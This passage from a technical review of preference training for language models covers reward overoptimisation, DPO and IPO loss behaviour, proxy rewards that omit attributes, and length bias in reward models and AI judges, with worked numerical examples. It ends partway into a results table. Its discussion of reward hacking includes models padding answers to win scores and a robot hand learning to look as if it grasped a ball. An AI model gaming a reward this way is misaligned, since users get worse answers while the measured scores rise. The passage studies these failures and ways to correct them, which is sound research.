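A more detailed reward model does not remove the conflict. Dong and colleagues split the reward model's excess error into two parts. One part comes from treating different answers as identical, and it shrinks as the model's features become more detailed. The other comes from pooled preferences that no single score can match, and it can grow because more detailed features reveal more of the disagreement. In their experiments on synthetic data and three real preference datasets, the total error was often lowest at an intermediate level of detail.

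### Data that would locate a peak

To find one judge's favourite level, developers need pairs of answers with midpoints on both sides of it. *As you like it* (Massimino and Davenport, 2018) studies how many comparisons this takes when the judge is consistent and the developer draws the answers at random. If several traits matter, the number needed is roughly proportional to the number of traits divided by the acceptable error. If the answers are all similar, the midpoints bunch together, and the comparisons show little more than which side of the bunch the favourite is on. If the answers are too spread out, many midpoints fall where the favourite could not plausibly be.

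For a single trait and a consistent judge, *Learning Distributions from Samples and Qualities* (2026) gives an error bound that is inversely proportional to the number of comparisons. With 300 independent pairs whose midpoints are spread evenly between 0 and 1,000 words, the bound places the judge's favourite length within about 12 words with 95% probability. It applies only if some midpoints fall close to the favourite. Massimino and Davenport find that using earlier answers to choose the next pair can save many comparisons. In the simplest case, each new midpoint halves the remaining range, so ten comparisons narrow a range of 1,000 words to about one word.

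When judges are inconsistent, choosing which pairs to compare involves a trade-off. The log-odds formula shows that a change in the favourite has more effect on choices between answers that are far apart. For the judge in the earlier example, comparisons of 190 with 210 words would need about 100 times as many labels as comparisons of 100 with 300 to locate the favourite equally precisely, if τ is known. But estimates from the wider pairs depend more on the assumption that being 100 words too short is exactly as bad as being 100 words too long. If the judge instead compares lengths by their ratio, an even split between 100 and 300 words points to a favourite of about 173 words rather than 200, while an even split between 190 and 210 still points to roughly 200.

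With many judges, the aim is to find how their favourites are distributed rather than to find a single favourite. Tatli, Chen and Vinayak (2024), in *Learning Populations of Preferences via Pairwise Comparison Queries*, show that anonymous comparisons can be enough for this, even if each person answers only one question. If people are consistent and differ only in their favourite length, the share who choose the shorter answer equals the share whose favourite is below the midpoint between the two lengths. Several pairs with different midpoints therefore show how favourites are distributed.

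In the example of the five judges, the midpoint is 125 words for the short and medium answers, 175 for the short and long, and 250 for the medium and long. The shorter answer received 60% of the votes in each of the first two comparisons and 100% in the third. So 60% of the judges have a favourite length below 125 words, none between 125 and 175, and 40% between 175 and 250. The Bradley-Terry model could not fit these votes, but the ideal-point model recovers the two groups.

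This method becomes unreliable when a second trait matters. Tatli and colleagues prove that with two or more traits, different distributions of people's favourite levels can produce the same votes. Answers that differ in length usually differ in content and tone too, so developers would need to vary length while keeping everything else as constant as possible.

Votes can be divided even when judges have the same tastes. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) show in *What Does Disagreement Mean?* that an even split could come from two groups with firm and opposite preferences, from judges who each choose at random, or from judges who have no preference but must pick an answer. Researchers cannot distinguish these cases using only anonymous forced choices.

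Asking the same judge twice can show whether a split vote comes from judges having different preferences or from each judge answering inconsistently. If 60% of judges always choose the short answer and 40% always choose the medium one, two different judges disagree 48% of the time, but a judge asked twice never changes their answer. If every judge instead has a 60% chance of choosing short each time, two different judges still disagree 48% of the time, and a judge asked twice changes their answer just as often. Letting judges abstain identifies those with no preference. Under the ideal-point model, if the answers differ only in length, an abstention also suggests that the judge's favourite length is about halfway between the two.

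Keeping track of who gave each label can also help show how preferences vary between judges. *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2026) studies judges whose utilities are linear in an answer's features and equally strong overall. One comparison per judge reveals only the average of their preferences. Two comparisons per judge reveal the full distribution, as does one comparison that also records whether the preference is strong. This result does not carry over directly to favourite lengths, because the proof requires pairs that differ in every direction in the feature space. Adding squared length as a feature would make ideal-point utilities linear, but pairs of real lengths cannot differ in every direction.

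A simpler option is to ask judges whether each answer is too short, too long or about right. If a judge calls a 300-word answer too long, that judge's preferred length is below 300 words. This holds whatever the other answer was like, and whether or not the judge dislikes too much length as strongly as too little. The share of judges who call the answer too long estimates the share who prefer fewer than 300 words. If judges call every answer in a dataset too short, developers know that the best length is greater than any in the dataset and that they need longer examples. Pairwise labels from the same answers would show only that the longer one tends to win.

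## Why can training push a trait past its best level?

Preference training can push a trait past its best level for two reasons. The learned reward may keep rising beyond that level, often because nearly all the compared responses fell below it. Or the reward may fit the judges' preferences perfectly, but the judges favour a higher level than the one that serves users best. In both cases, whether the trait passes its best level depends on how strongly developers optimise for the reward.

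### An example with word counts

This illustrative example uses round numbers. A starting model's answer lengths follow a bell curve with a mean of 150 words and a standard deviation, σ, of 50. All the judges have the ideal-point utility from the previous section, with a favourite length of 250 words and a tolerance, τ, of 100. For now, 250 words is also the best length for users.

Developers draw both answers in each pair from the starting model. Only about one pair in 430 has a midpoint above 250 words, so the longer answer is almost always the likelier winner. The log-odds that it wins are the difference in length multiplied by (250 − m) / τ², where m is the midpoint. The midpoints average 150 words, so a straight-line reward fitted to these log-odds has a slope of

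(250 − 150) / 100² = 0.01 per word

The line describes typical pairs in the data well. But it keeps rising after 250 words, where the judges' utility starts to fall.

The KL-regularised solution multiplies the starting probability of each length by exp(reward / β). Multiplying a bell curve by the exponential of a straight line shifts the curve by σ² × slope / β without changing its width. For this line,

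change in mean length = k × (250 − 150), where k = σ² / (βτ²)

If the developers had learned the judges' true utility instead, the probability of a length t after training would be proportional to

exp(−(t − 150)² / (2σ²) − (t − 250)² / (2βτ²))

This is another bell curve. Its mean is a weighted average of 150 and 250, with weights 1/σ² and 1/(βτ²), so

change in mean length = k / (1 + k) × (250 − 150)

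| β | k | Mean length with the straight line | Mean length with the true curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 200 | 183 |
| 0.25 | 1 | 250 | 200 |
| 0.1 | 2.5 | 400 | 221 |

Because k / (1 + k) is always less than 1, the true curve never takes the mean past 250 words, however small β is, but the straight line takes it past 250 whenever k is greater than 1.

With weak optimisation, the line gives better results than the curve, even though it is the faulty reward. At β = 0.5, the judges' average utility is −0.25 with the line and −0.31 with the curve, because the KL penalty limits how much training changes both models and the line counteracts it more strongly. Developers who compared the rewards only at this setting would wrongly choose the line. With stronger optimisation, at β = 0.1, the averages are −1.25 with the line and −0.08 with the curve. The untrained model's average is −0.63,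 so strong optimisation of the line is worse than no training.

Whether training overshoots depends on β, how much the trait varies in the starting model's answers, and the judges' tolerance. If the starting lengths had a standard deviation of 100 words instead of 50, k would be four times as large, and the line would give a mean of 350 words even at β = 0.5. Halving the judges' tolerance would have the same effect. A β that prevents overshooting for one trait may therefore be too small for another.

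### Repeating the process

Developers can collect fresh comparisons from the trained model, fit a new reward and train again. In the example, the new line's slope depends on the distance between the current mean and 250 words. If the mean is 400, most midpoints are above 250, so the shorter answer tends to win and the new line slopes downwards. If each round also uses the latest model as the reference for the KL penalty, it multiplies the distance from 250 words by (1 − k).

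| β | k | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 150 | 200 | 225 | 238 |
| 0.25 | 1 | 150 | 250 | 250 | 250 |
| 0.167 | 1.5 | 150 | 300 | 225 | 263 |
| 0.1 | 2.5 | 150 | 400 | 25 | 588 |

*Mean length in words after each round with a straight-line reward.*

When k is below 1, the error shrinks steadily. Between 1 and 2, the mean alternates between above and below 250 but gets closer each round. Above 2, it still alternates but gets further away each round. A fourth round at β = 0.1 would give a mean of −256 words, which is impossible, so the example no longer applies by then.

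These figures assume the spread of lengths stays at 50 words. If training made answer lengths more uniform, σ and therefore k would fall, and the swings could shrink over time. With the true curve, each round brings the mean closer to 250 without crossing it.

The choice of reference model also affects the result. Suppose developers collect new comparisons each round but always restart training from the original model, with β at 0.25. The first round gives a mean of 250 words. The new comparisons show no overall preference for longer or shorter answers, so the next reward is flat and the restarted model stays at 150 words. If the developers kept discarding the old comparisons, the mean would continue to alternate between 250 and 150. Keeping comparisons from every round would help more if the reward could curve with length, because pairs with midpoints above and below 250 words would show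 where the peak is.

The example is simplified in several ways. Real lengths can't be negative, and their distribution usually has a long tail. The best length varies between prompts, and a reward for accuracy or relevance might discourage padding. The example also assumes that developers know the log-odds exactly and that training reaches the exact solution. The usual Bradley-Terry loss would give a slightly shallower line. Most importantly, the example treats the reward model as either a straight line or a perfect curve, whereas a real one may match the judges' preferences closely at lengths that appear in its data and extrapolate badly elsewhere.

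### Overoptimisation in language models

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured a similar rise and fall with GPT-3 models. Human labels would have been too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges, and its "gold" scores defined how good an answer was. They used its labels to train smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, and then optimised a language model against each one. As optimisation got stronger, the gold score rose, peaked and then fell, even as the smaller reward model's score kept rising.

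If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the change in gold score was close to

d × (a − b × d) for best-of-N

d × (a − b × log d) for reinforcement learning

where a and b depend on the reward model and its training data. The best-of-N formula peaks at d = a / (2b). Gao and colleagues chose it using values of N up to 1,000 and then confirmed that it predicted the results up to 60,000.

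The word-count example leads to the same formula. With the straight-line reward, the judges' average utility changes by exactly d × (0.71 − 0.25 × d). Utility peaks at a KL divergence of 2, where the mean length is 250 words. The straight-line reward itself increases by 0.71 × d, without limit. In the experiments, too, the smaller reward models' scores eventually grew roughly in proportion to d. Other faults could produce a similar curve, so this match doesn't prove that those reward models went wrong in the same way.

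Random errors in the reward probably do not explain the fall. Gao and colleagues show that if the learned score were the gold score plus independent, normally distributed noise, stronger optimisation would raise the gold score less than the learned score, but would still raise it. They attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike those in the reward model's training data. Their example is a reward model that learns from its data that longer answers are better and applies this rule to lengths where it no longer holds. They had seen optimised models write very long answers when a short one would have been better. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026), a survey of such failures, gives much the same explanation.

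Larger reward models and more comparisons both reduced the problem, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. Adding a KL penalty to reinforcement learning made training settle closer to the starting model, much like stopping early, but did not improve the gold score at any given distance from that model. The researchers warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

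Gao and colleagues also estimated the benefit of repeated rounds of fresh labels. If n rounds each cover an equal part of the total distance d, their formula predicts a final gold score higher by b × d × log n. This assumes that a and b stay the same in every round and that the distances add up. In the word-count example, fresh labels help in the same way when k is small, but they can't fix training that takes overly large steps. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* left repeated rounds for future work, and three years later *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) still found no systematic study of them.

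A newer experiment measured how far a given amount of data lets developers optimise. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the judge and trained smaller ones on between 600 and 300,000 of its comparisons. Their theory predicts that the best achievable gain grows roughly as

√(min(log M, K))

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence that developers allow. Optimising beyond about log M mostly exploits the reward model's errors. In the experiments, a curve based on √(log M) explained about 95% to 99% of the variation in the peak gain, with both best-of-N and an idealised version of KL-regularised training.

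Extra data therefore has sharply diminishing returns. In the simplest form of the theory, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the best achievable gain by only about 40%. But the theory treats each answer's true quality as unrelated to any other's, so it doesn't cover a reward model that extends a trend too far. If the model learned that trend from answers on one side of the trait's best level, a few comparisons from the other side could help much more than many more from the same side.

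### When judges want more than users need

So far, the judges' favourite length has also been the best one for users. Suppose instead that the judges like 350 words best, perhaps because longer answers look more thorough, while users do best with 250. Even if the developers learn the judges' utility exactly, the mean length after training is

150 + k / (1 + k) × (350 − 150)

The mean is 217 words at β = 0.5, 250 at β = 0.25 and 293 at β = 0.1. As β gets smaller, the mean approaches 350 but can't exceed it, whereas the mean under a straight-line reward can. More comparisons and a more flexible reward model only bring the mean closer to 350, as do repeated rounds with labels from the same judges.

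Preferences can mislead in this way, as in the note-taking experiment described earlier, where participants liked the most automated notes best but learned least from them. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that labels can differ from what people really want, and cite a robotic hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it was grasping a ball. Their experiments could not detect this problem because the gold reward model both supplied the labels and defined the right answer. The experiments by Aouad and colleagues have the same limitation.

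Developers can tell the two causes apart by having new judges rate the trained model's answers and separately measuring how well those answers serve users. If the reward extended a trend too far, the judges' ratings should fall along with users' results once the trait passes its best level. If the judges themselves prefer too much of the trait, their ratings will keep rising while users' results get worse.

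### Why DPO can push without limit

DPO has no separate reward model to extrapolate, but it can still push too hard. For each preference pair, let h be the log of the factor by which training has multiplied the odds of the winner against the loser. The DPO loss is

−log sigmoid(β × h)

This loss falls whenever h increases, so only labels that favour the other answer can stop training from increasing h further. If 73% of judges prefer answer A to answer B, the average loss is lowest when β × h is about 1. If every label favours A, no finite value of β × h minimizes the loss, and the optimal solution gives B a probability of zero.

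Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) point out in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* that when one side always wins, the KL penalty has no effect on the final solution, whatever the value of β. Most pairs have few labels, so the labels are often unanimous even when judges disagree. If 80% of people prefer A, three randomly chosen judges will all pick A about half the time, and a pair labeled by a single judge is always unanimous.

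Training with a separate reward model is less prone to this problem. A perfect fit to unanimous labels would require infinitely large score differences, but developers usually regularise the reward model, which keeps its scores finite. DPO has no separate reward model, so it lacks this protection. Developers can stop DPO early, but then the stopping time, rather than β, limits how far training pushes the trait.

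Azar and colleagues propose identity preference optimization (IPO), which replaces the DPO loss with

(h − 1 / (2β))²

IPO's loss is lowest at a finite margin, h = 1 / (2β), and going past that margin raises the loss as much as falling short by the same amount. Reaching it multiplies the winner's odds against the loser by about 2.7 at β = 0.5 and by about 148 at β = 0.1.

Suppose a model starts with two equally likely answers and judges always prefer the first. DPO's solution always gives the first answer, whatever β is. With IPO, the first answer's probability is 62% at β = 1, 73% at β = 0.5 and 99% at β = 0.1. Azar and colleagues confirmed the difference by training a very small model with three possible answers. When one answer beat both of the others, DPO drove its probability to 1 at every β they tried, while IPO stayed near the starting probabilities if β was large. When an answer never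 won, DPO drove its probability to 0. These tests show how the losses behave, but they didn't use a language model, so they don't measure how much IPO improves real answers.

IPO aims for the same finite margin in every pair, but this approach has limits. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) explains that if the starting model favours the losing answer by more than this margin, a perfectly trained model still favours it. More importantly for overshoot, *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) notes that IPO controls the ratio between two answers' probabilities, but not how far each probability moves from its starting value.

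DPO has the same gap. When both answers in a pair become less likely, as described earlier, the lost probability must go to other answers. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) notes that two models can improve equally on the DPO loss while redistributing probability very differently. After training on a pair in which a 180-word answer was preferred to a 120-word one, a model might write both answers less often and 400-word answers more often, and the loss for that pair would not measure the increase in 400-word answers.

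### Overoptimisation without a reward model

The rise and fall that Gao and colleagues observed also occurs with direct methods. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. They used DPO, IPO and SLiC, each with seven values of β. GPT-4 compared the models' summaries with those in the dataset. As the models moved further from their starting point, their win rates rose and then fell. With a weak KL constraint, performance often peaked after only a quarter of the training data.

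IPO was less prone to this than DPO or SLiC, as its finite margin would suggest, and the largest model trained with IPO showed little or no decline. The 1-billion-parameter model started to decline almost immediately. GPT-4 win rates are an imperfect measure of quality because GPT-4 is biased toward certain styles and lengths.

The experiment also gives some evidence for the straight-line explanation. Rafailov and colleagues used a linear fit to test how well an answer's length alone predicted the change in its log-probability during training. Length explained more of the change in smaller models, which also declined sooner. But it also explained more when the KL constraint was tight, so reliance on length does not by itself account for the decline. Adding a length correction to the training loss changed the win rates but did not stop them from falling.

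Choosing β more carefully may not solve the problem, because a good value need not exist. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024) constructs an artificial example in which no value of β works well for DPO. Small values lead to overoptimisation, and large ones bias the model too strongly towards its starting point.

Repeated rounds of DPO or IPO can also become unstable. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) analyses training in which each round draws some of its comparisons from the latest model and moves the reference towards it. The paper proves that the answers' probabilities can oscillate indefinitely when preferences form a cycle, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A. This is more likely with stronger optimisation, more comparisons from the latest model and a reference that follows that model more closely. When preferences have a consistent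 order, the same changes make the model give the top-ranked answer almost every time.

To test this, they simulated repeated training with preferences based on human ratings of four answers per prompt. They compared each pair on a randomly chosen quality, which produced cycles in 118 of about 5,000 sets of preferences. The rest had a consistent order. Both patterns appeared as predicted.

In the word-count example, the mean swings only because the reward is a straight line, not because of cycles in the judges' preferences. Judges who share one favourite length have no such cycles. Chen and colleagues let every answer have its own probability, so in their analysis training would concentrate on the answer closest to that length.

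Keeping the reference close to a fixed model makes oscillation from cyclic preferences less likely, but with a straight-line reward, returning to the original model each round can make the swings worse. Weaker optimisation helps in both cases.

### Rewards that leave something out

A trait can also rise too far when increasing it means giving up something the reward doesn't measure. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models this problem mathematically. A person's utility rises with each of several attributes of the world, but a shared constraint, such as limited time or space, stops them all from increasing indefinitely. A system maximises a proxy for that utility, which rewards some of the attributes and omits at least one.

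Their first result is that if the system settles on a final state, every attribute omitted from the proxy ends up at its lowest possible value. If one were still above that value, the system could reduce it further and use the freed resources to raise the proxy.

The main theorem gives two conditions under which maximising the proxy eventually pushes utility below any chosen level, whichever attributes the proxy includes. First, moving far enough in any direction must lead to states that are either impossible or bad for the person. This holds, for example, when the attributes contribute to utility separately and each brings less and less benefit for the resources it uses. Second, an omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough.

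An invented example shows how a middle level can be best even though more of each attribute is better. Let D be how detailed an answer is and E how easy it is to use, with D + E limited to 10 because readers have limited time. If utility is √D + √E, the best answer has 5 of each and a utility of 4.47. A model that starts with D = 2 and E = 8 has a utility of 4.24. Training it on a proxy that rewards only detail raises utility until D reaches 5, then lowers it to 3.16 at D = 10 and E = 0, leaving the user worse off than at the start. The loss is limited only because E can't fall below zero. The theorem's unlimited losses require an attribute with a low enough minimum.

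The theorem also assumes that the system pursues the proxy as far as possible. A KL penalty or early stopping can prevent that, so the theorem does not imply that every imperfect reward makes a language model worse. In preference training, the reward model learns from overall judgments, so developers don't usually choose which attributes it leaves out. It can miss an attribute that judges don't notice or that hardly varies in the comparisons. For example, a judge who skims two answers may not notice how long a user would take to find the useful part.

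Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also identify two ways to avoid the harm. One is to keep the omitted attributes at their current values while the system improves the others, though this is hard without knowing what the omitted attributes are. The other is to update the proxy regularly so that it always rewards the attributes that currently bring the most benefit for the resources they use. They prove that these updates improve utility if the system wastes no resources and changes the world slowly relative to how often the proxy is updated. The requirement for slow change resembles the limit on k in the word-count example, where fresh comparisons correct the length only if each round of training changes it by a small enough amount.

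## How much does preference training lengthen answers, and can the bias be removed?

In published experiments, preference training has made answers from a quarter longer to more than twice as long. Some of this growth comes from length bias, the tendency of judges and reward models to score longer answers higher than their content justifies. Developers can remove much of the link between length and reward, but the usual methods don't teach a model how long an answer should be.

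### How much longer answers become

In *A Long Way to Go* (2023), Singhal, Xu and colleagues trained Llama-7B, a small open model, with reinforcement learning on three sets of preference pairs. In WebGPT, people compared answers to general questions. In Stack, the labels came from upvotes on technical answers. In RLCD, a language model deliberately wrote one good and one bad reply for each pair, so no person judged them.

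| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean length before training (tokens) | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Mean length after training (tokens) | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Pairs in which the longer answer won | 56% | 60% | 63% |
| Correlation between length and learned reward | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Share of reward gain left after controlling for length | 2% | 53% | 27% |

To control for length, the researchers grouped answers into 20-token length ranges and compared the average reward before and after training within each range. They then averaged these differences, giving more weight to ranges with more answers. On WebGPT, the reward rose by 0.82 overall but by only 0.02 among answers of similar length.

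For WebGPT and Stack, answers from before and after training hardly overlapped in length, so many length groups contained few answers from one of the two models. The researchers also tripled the KL penalty to increase the overlap, and the shares were then 15%, 57% and 19%. These percentages describe the reward model's scores, not answer quality. If a longer answer scored higher because it included more useful information, the control would still attribute the gain to length.

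The labels favoured longer answers only slightly, yet the learned rewards depended heavily on length. On WebGPT, always picking the longer answer would have matched the label 56% of the time. Singhal and colleagues tracked the reward models during training and found that the models gave the two answers in most pairs nearly equal scores. When a model did score one answer far above the other, it was usually the longer one, even when the label favoured the shorter. Reward models seem to learn length easily from data in which other differences are hard to learn.

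DPO can amplify a small difference in the same way. In *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, Park, Ermon and colleagues (2024) trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model on dialogues and on summaries of Reddit posts. In the dialogue data, preferred replies averaged 80 tokens and rejected ones 76; for summaries, the averages were 38 and 35. After DPO, answers were about twice as long on average, well outside the usual range of the data, and smaller values of β made them longer still. The straight-line reward in the previous section's example had the same effect.

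The increase was smaller in Tülu 2, the predecessor of Tülu 3. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (Hu, Song and colleagues, 2024) found that DPO lengthened Tülu 2's answers by 39% to 45%, depending on model size. All these experiments used open models from 2023 or earlier, so preference training may lengthen the answers of current commercial models by a different amount.

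### A reward based only on length

Singhal and colleagues also replaced the learned reward with a formula that ignored everything except length:

reward = 1 − |length / L − 1|

The reward is highest when the answer has L tokens, and it falls by the same amount for each token above or below L. The researchers set L to 156 for WebGPT, 250 for Stack and 120 for RLCD. AI judges, used in place of people, compared the trained models' answers with the starting model's on 500 prompts per dataset.

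| Method | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned reward | 58% (230 tokens) | 58% (257) | 63% (94) |
| Length-only reward | 56% (118) | 59% (252) | 64% (98) |
| Length-only reward, no KL penalty | 53% (167) | 58% (248) | 51% (163) |
| Longest of eight answers from the starting model | 48% (141) | 57% (249) | 52% (117) |

*Win rate against the starting model, with mean length in brackets.*

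The length-only reward did about as well as the learned one, but the judges weren't simply picking longer answers. On WebGPT and RLCD, choosing the longest of eight answers from the starting model gave longer answers on average than length-only training did, yet those answers won less often. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the difference came from the KL penalty, which discourages text that is unlikely under the starting model. Repetitive text is unlikely under that model, so the penalty may have pushed the trained model to reach the target length by adding description instead.

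The researchers chose length targets that let answers grow without becoming too long. The experiment therefore shows that training for moderately longer answers can win as many comparisons as training on a learned reward, but not that even longer answers would keep winning.

### Words without content

The Arena votes and the experiment with lawyers could not fully separate a preference for longer answers from a preference for what the extra words contain. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) tried to do so by making pairs of answers that differed mainly in one feature. For length, they asked GPT-4o to lengthen an answer without changing anything else, and then to shorten the result. They compared the two rewritten versions so that any side effects of rewriting would appear in both.

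Four reward models gave the longer version of an answer a higher score 60.1% of the time on average. People preferred the longer version in 33.7% of cases, based on the majority of three judgments for each of 100 pairs. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, acting as judges, also chose the longer version more often than people did. The two versions did not always differ only in length. In a sample pair about the benefits of exercise, the longer version added details such as "30 minutes daily".

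People respond differently when extra length brings more information. Hu and colleagues asked people to compare GPT-4's ordinary answers with answers it wrote when told to be detailed or brief. The detailed answers won 61.6% of comparisons, and the brief ones won 10.8%. Together, the two experiments suggest that people value information and dislike padding, at least at the lengths tested.

Automated judges with a length bias don't always reward padding. When Hu and colleagues repeated GPT-4's answer three times, GPT-4 as a judge chose the single copy more often. It also penalised long answers full of loosely related details.

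Newer automated judges still tend to rank longer answers higher. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026), eight models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, answered 620 questions from practising physicians, and each model then ranked all eight answers to every question. After the researchers accounted for the question, the judge, the model that wrote the answer and its position in the list, answers twice as long ranked 1.31 places higher on average (95% interval 1.20 to 1.43). In simulated consultations with patients, the difference was 1.66 to 3.00 places, depending on how many turns the judges saw.

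This association does not prove that the judges favoured length itself, because completeness was one of the scoring criteria and the longer answers may have been more complete. The physicians' review was unfinished, so there was no human ranking to compare with the models'. Like the Arena analysis, this one estimated a single change per doubling of length, so it could not have found a peak.

### Comparing answers at equal length

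If the judge favors longer answers, a model's win rate may rise only because training made its answers longer. AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which an AI judge compares a model's answers with those of a reference model, therefore has a length-controlled version. It fits a statistical model of the judge's choices that includes a term for the difference in length, then removes that term to estimate the win rate at equal length.

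Hu and colleagues found large gaps between these estimates and people's choices. The table shows how often three kinds of GPT-4 answers beat the model's ordinary ones.

| Instruction to GPT-4 | People | GPT-4 as judge | GPT-4 with length control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Be concise | 10.8% | 16.0% | 35.2% |
| Give detail | 61.6% | 65.8% | 54.1% |
| Give detail, stay relevant and be logical | 66.7% | 70.2% | 49.4% |

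Hu and colleagues conclude that correcting for length after the judge has chosen is unreliable. But the length-controlled figure estimates the result if the answers were equally long, whereas people saw answers of different lengths. The figure should differ somewhat from people's choices if they like the extra information in longer answers, because the correction removes the effect of that preference along with any liking for padding.

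Their alternative, AdapAlpaca, compares answers of similar length. GPT-4 writes five reference answers to each question, one in each 200-word band from 0–200 to 800–1,000 words, and the benchmark compares the tested answer with the reference in the same band. With matched references, the win rates judged by GPT-4 and by people differed by about one percentage point.

When answers were compared with the length-matched references, about two thirds of DPO's measured improvement remained for the smallest Tülu 2 model and about five sixths for the largest. DPO raised the smallest model's win rate by 4.7 points on ordinary AlpacaEval and 3.2 points on AdapAlpaca, and the largest model's by 8.3 and 7.0 points. These shares are far larger than the share of the reward gain that remained on WebGPT, but they measure something different, because the win rates come from a judge's choices and the WebGPT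 result comes from a reward model's scores.

Neither method tests whether an answer is the right length. AdapAlpaca compares a 900-word reply to a yes-or-no question with another reply of about 900 words, so the first reply can win even if 20 words would have been enough.

### Changing the preference pairs

A simple way to reduce length bias in the data is to discard pairs until, for any difference in length, the longer answer is preferred as often as the shorter one. Singhal and colleagues tried this on all three datasets.

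| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model's accuracy, original data | 61.5% | 70.0% | 80.0% |
| Accuracy, balanced data | 52.6% | 61.9% | 73.1% |
| Correlation with length, original data | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Correlation with length, balanced data | −0.13 | −0.09 | 0.62 |

Balancing worked best on Stack. The final model's answers fell from 257 tokens to 148, and AI judges preferred them to the ordinary trained model's answers 57% of the time. On RLCD, long answers still received higher rewards, and the final model won only 44% of comparisons. On WebGPT, the balanced reward model was only slightly better than chance.

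Part of the lost accuracy may be harmless, because a reward model can match many labels by favouring longer answers, and its accuracy should fall when it stops doing so. But discarding pairs also leaves less data for learning anything else.

Bharadwaj and colleagues instead added training pairs. They took existing pairs in which neither answer showed the unwanted feature, had GPT-4o add it to the losing answer, and kept the winner unchanged. After further training on 1,000 such pairs for length, the reward models chose the longer version 15.2 percentage points less often (95% interval 0.7 to 29.7). Training on pairs for length, jargon and vagueness together lowered that rate from 60.1% to 45.2%, still above people's rate of 33.7%. It also reduced performance on a general benchmark of reward models by about 0.9%.

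Training the reward models to choose longer answers less often did not clearly make them agree with people more. After training on length alone, their disagreement rate fell by 3.4 points, with an interval from a fall of 17.8 to a rise of 11.0. Before the extra training, the models chose answers with list formatting about as often as people did. Afterwards they chose them less often, and disagreement rose from 12.6% to 17.3%, although this change could also be due to chance. Training on pairs in which the answer with the added feature always loses pushes a reward model away from that feature, and can push it past people's actual preference.

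Kim, Oh and Lee (2025), in *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF through a Causal Lens*, used GPT-4o-mini to rewrite answers in two ways, so that they could separate the effect of length from that of content. Some rewrites changed the length but kept the meaning, and others changed the information but kept the length about the same. They started from pairs in which the preferred answer was longer, and counted a pair as biased if changing only the length reversed a reward model's ranking in more than half of the tests. Of about 50,000 pairs, 47% were biased. The rate would probably be different if the sample had included pairs in which the shorter answer was preferred.

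For each biased pair, the researchers rewrote the longer answer to match the shorter one's length and trained the reward model to prefer the answer they had not rewritten. They also trained it to prefer original answers to less informative ones of the same length. The labels for the length-matched pairs came from a reward model's rankings, so the labels could repeat that model's mistakes about content.

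One test used Arena votes in which people had preferred a clearly shorter answer. The original reward model agreed with people in 25% of these cases and the retrained one in 49%, close to the 50% expected from choosing at random. Retraining also lowered accuracy on ordinary chat questions from 72% to 49%, and the retrained model averaged 51% across a wider benchmark. The retrained model no longer preferred long answers, but it showed little ability to recognise better ones.

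Even so, training a language model with this reward instead of the original raised its length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval from 19.0% to 37.2% and its ordinary win rate from 28.5% to 32.6%, while making its answers 45% shorter. The reward model's near-chance accuracy does not explain this improvement, so the test is worth repeating with human judges.

### Separating length inside the reward model

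Developers can change how the reward model uses length instead of changing the data. The simplest method subtracts a fixed amount from the reward for every token. Singhal and colleagues tried a similar penalty, scaled to the spread of the rewards. On WebGPT and Stack, training with the penalty failed to raise the reward. On RLCD, answers shrank from 94 tokens to 72, but the model won only 44% of comparisons with the one trained without the penalty.

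Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) had more success with a fixed penalty, but the method they developed in *ODIN* worked better. Their reward model produces two scores, and the usual Bradley-Terry loss trains the sum of the two to predict people's choices. Extra terms in the loss push one score to correlate with length and the other not to. Developers then discard the length score and train the language model on the other.

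The researchers compared methods by training models with many different settings and plotting each model's score from an AI judge against its average answer length. At a given length, ODIN's models generally scored higher than those trained with a fixed penalty. A stronger KL penalty also prevented very long answers, but mainly by keeping the model close to its starting point, so quality improved much less.

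Both methods assume that the bias grows linearly with length. Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, first measured its shape by training a small network to predict an ordinary reward model's score from the number of tokens alone. The score rose almost linearly up to about 100 tokens, then levelled off, and in some cases fell slightly. In an earlier version, Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025) described the scores of long answers as varying randomly, so the exact shape for long answers is uncertain.

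They then retrained the reward model to predict people's choices while keeping its scores uncorrelated with the fitted curve. They alternated between training the reward model and training the network that fits the curve, eight steps at a time, so that the curve could follow any remaining bias. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-7B, an open model.

| Reward model | Accuracy when people chose the longer answer | Accuracy when people chose the shorter answer | Overall accuracy | Length-controlled win rate after DPO | Mean tokens after DPO |
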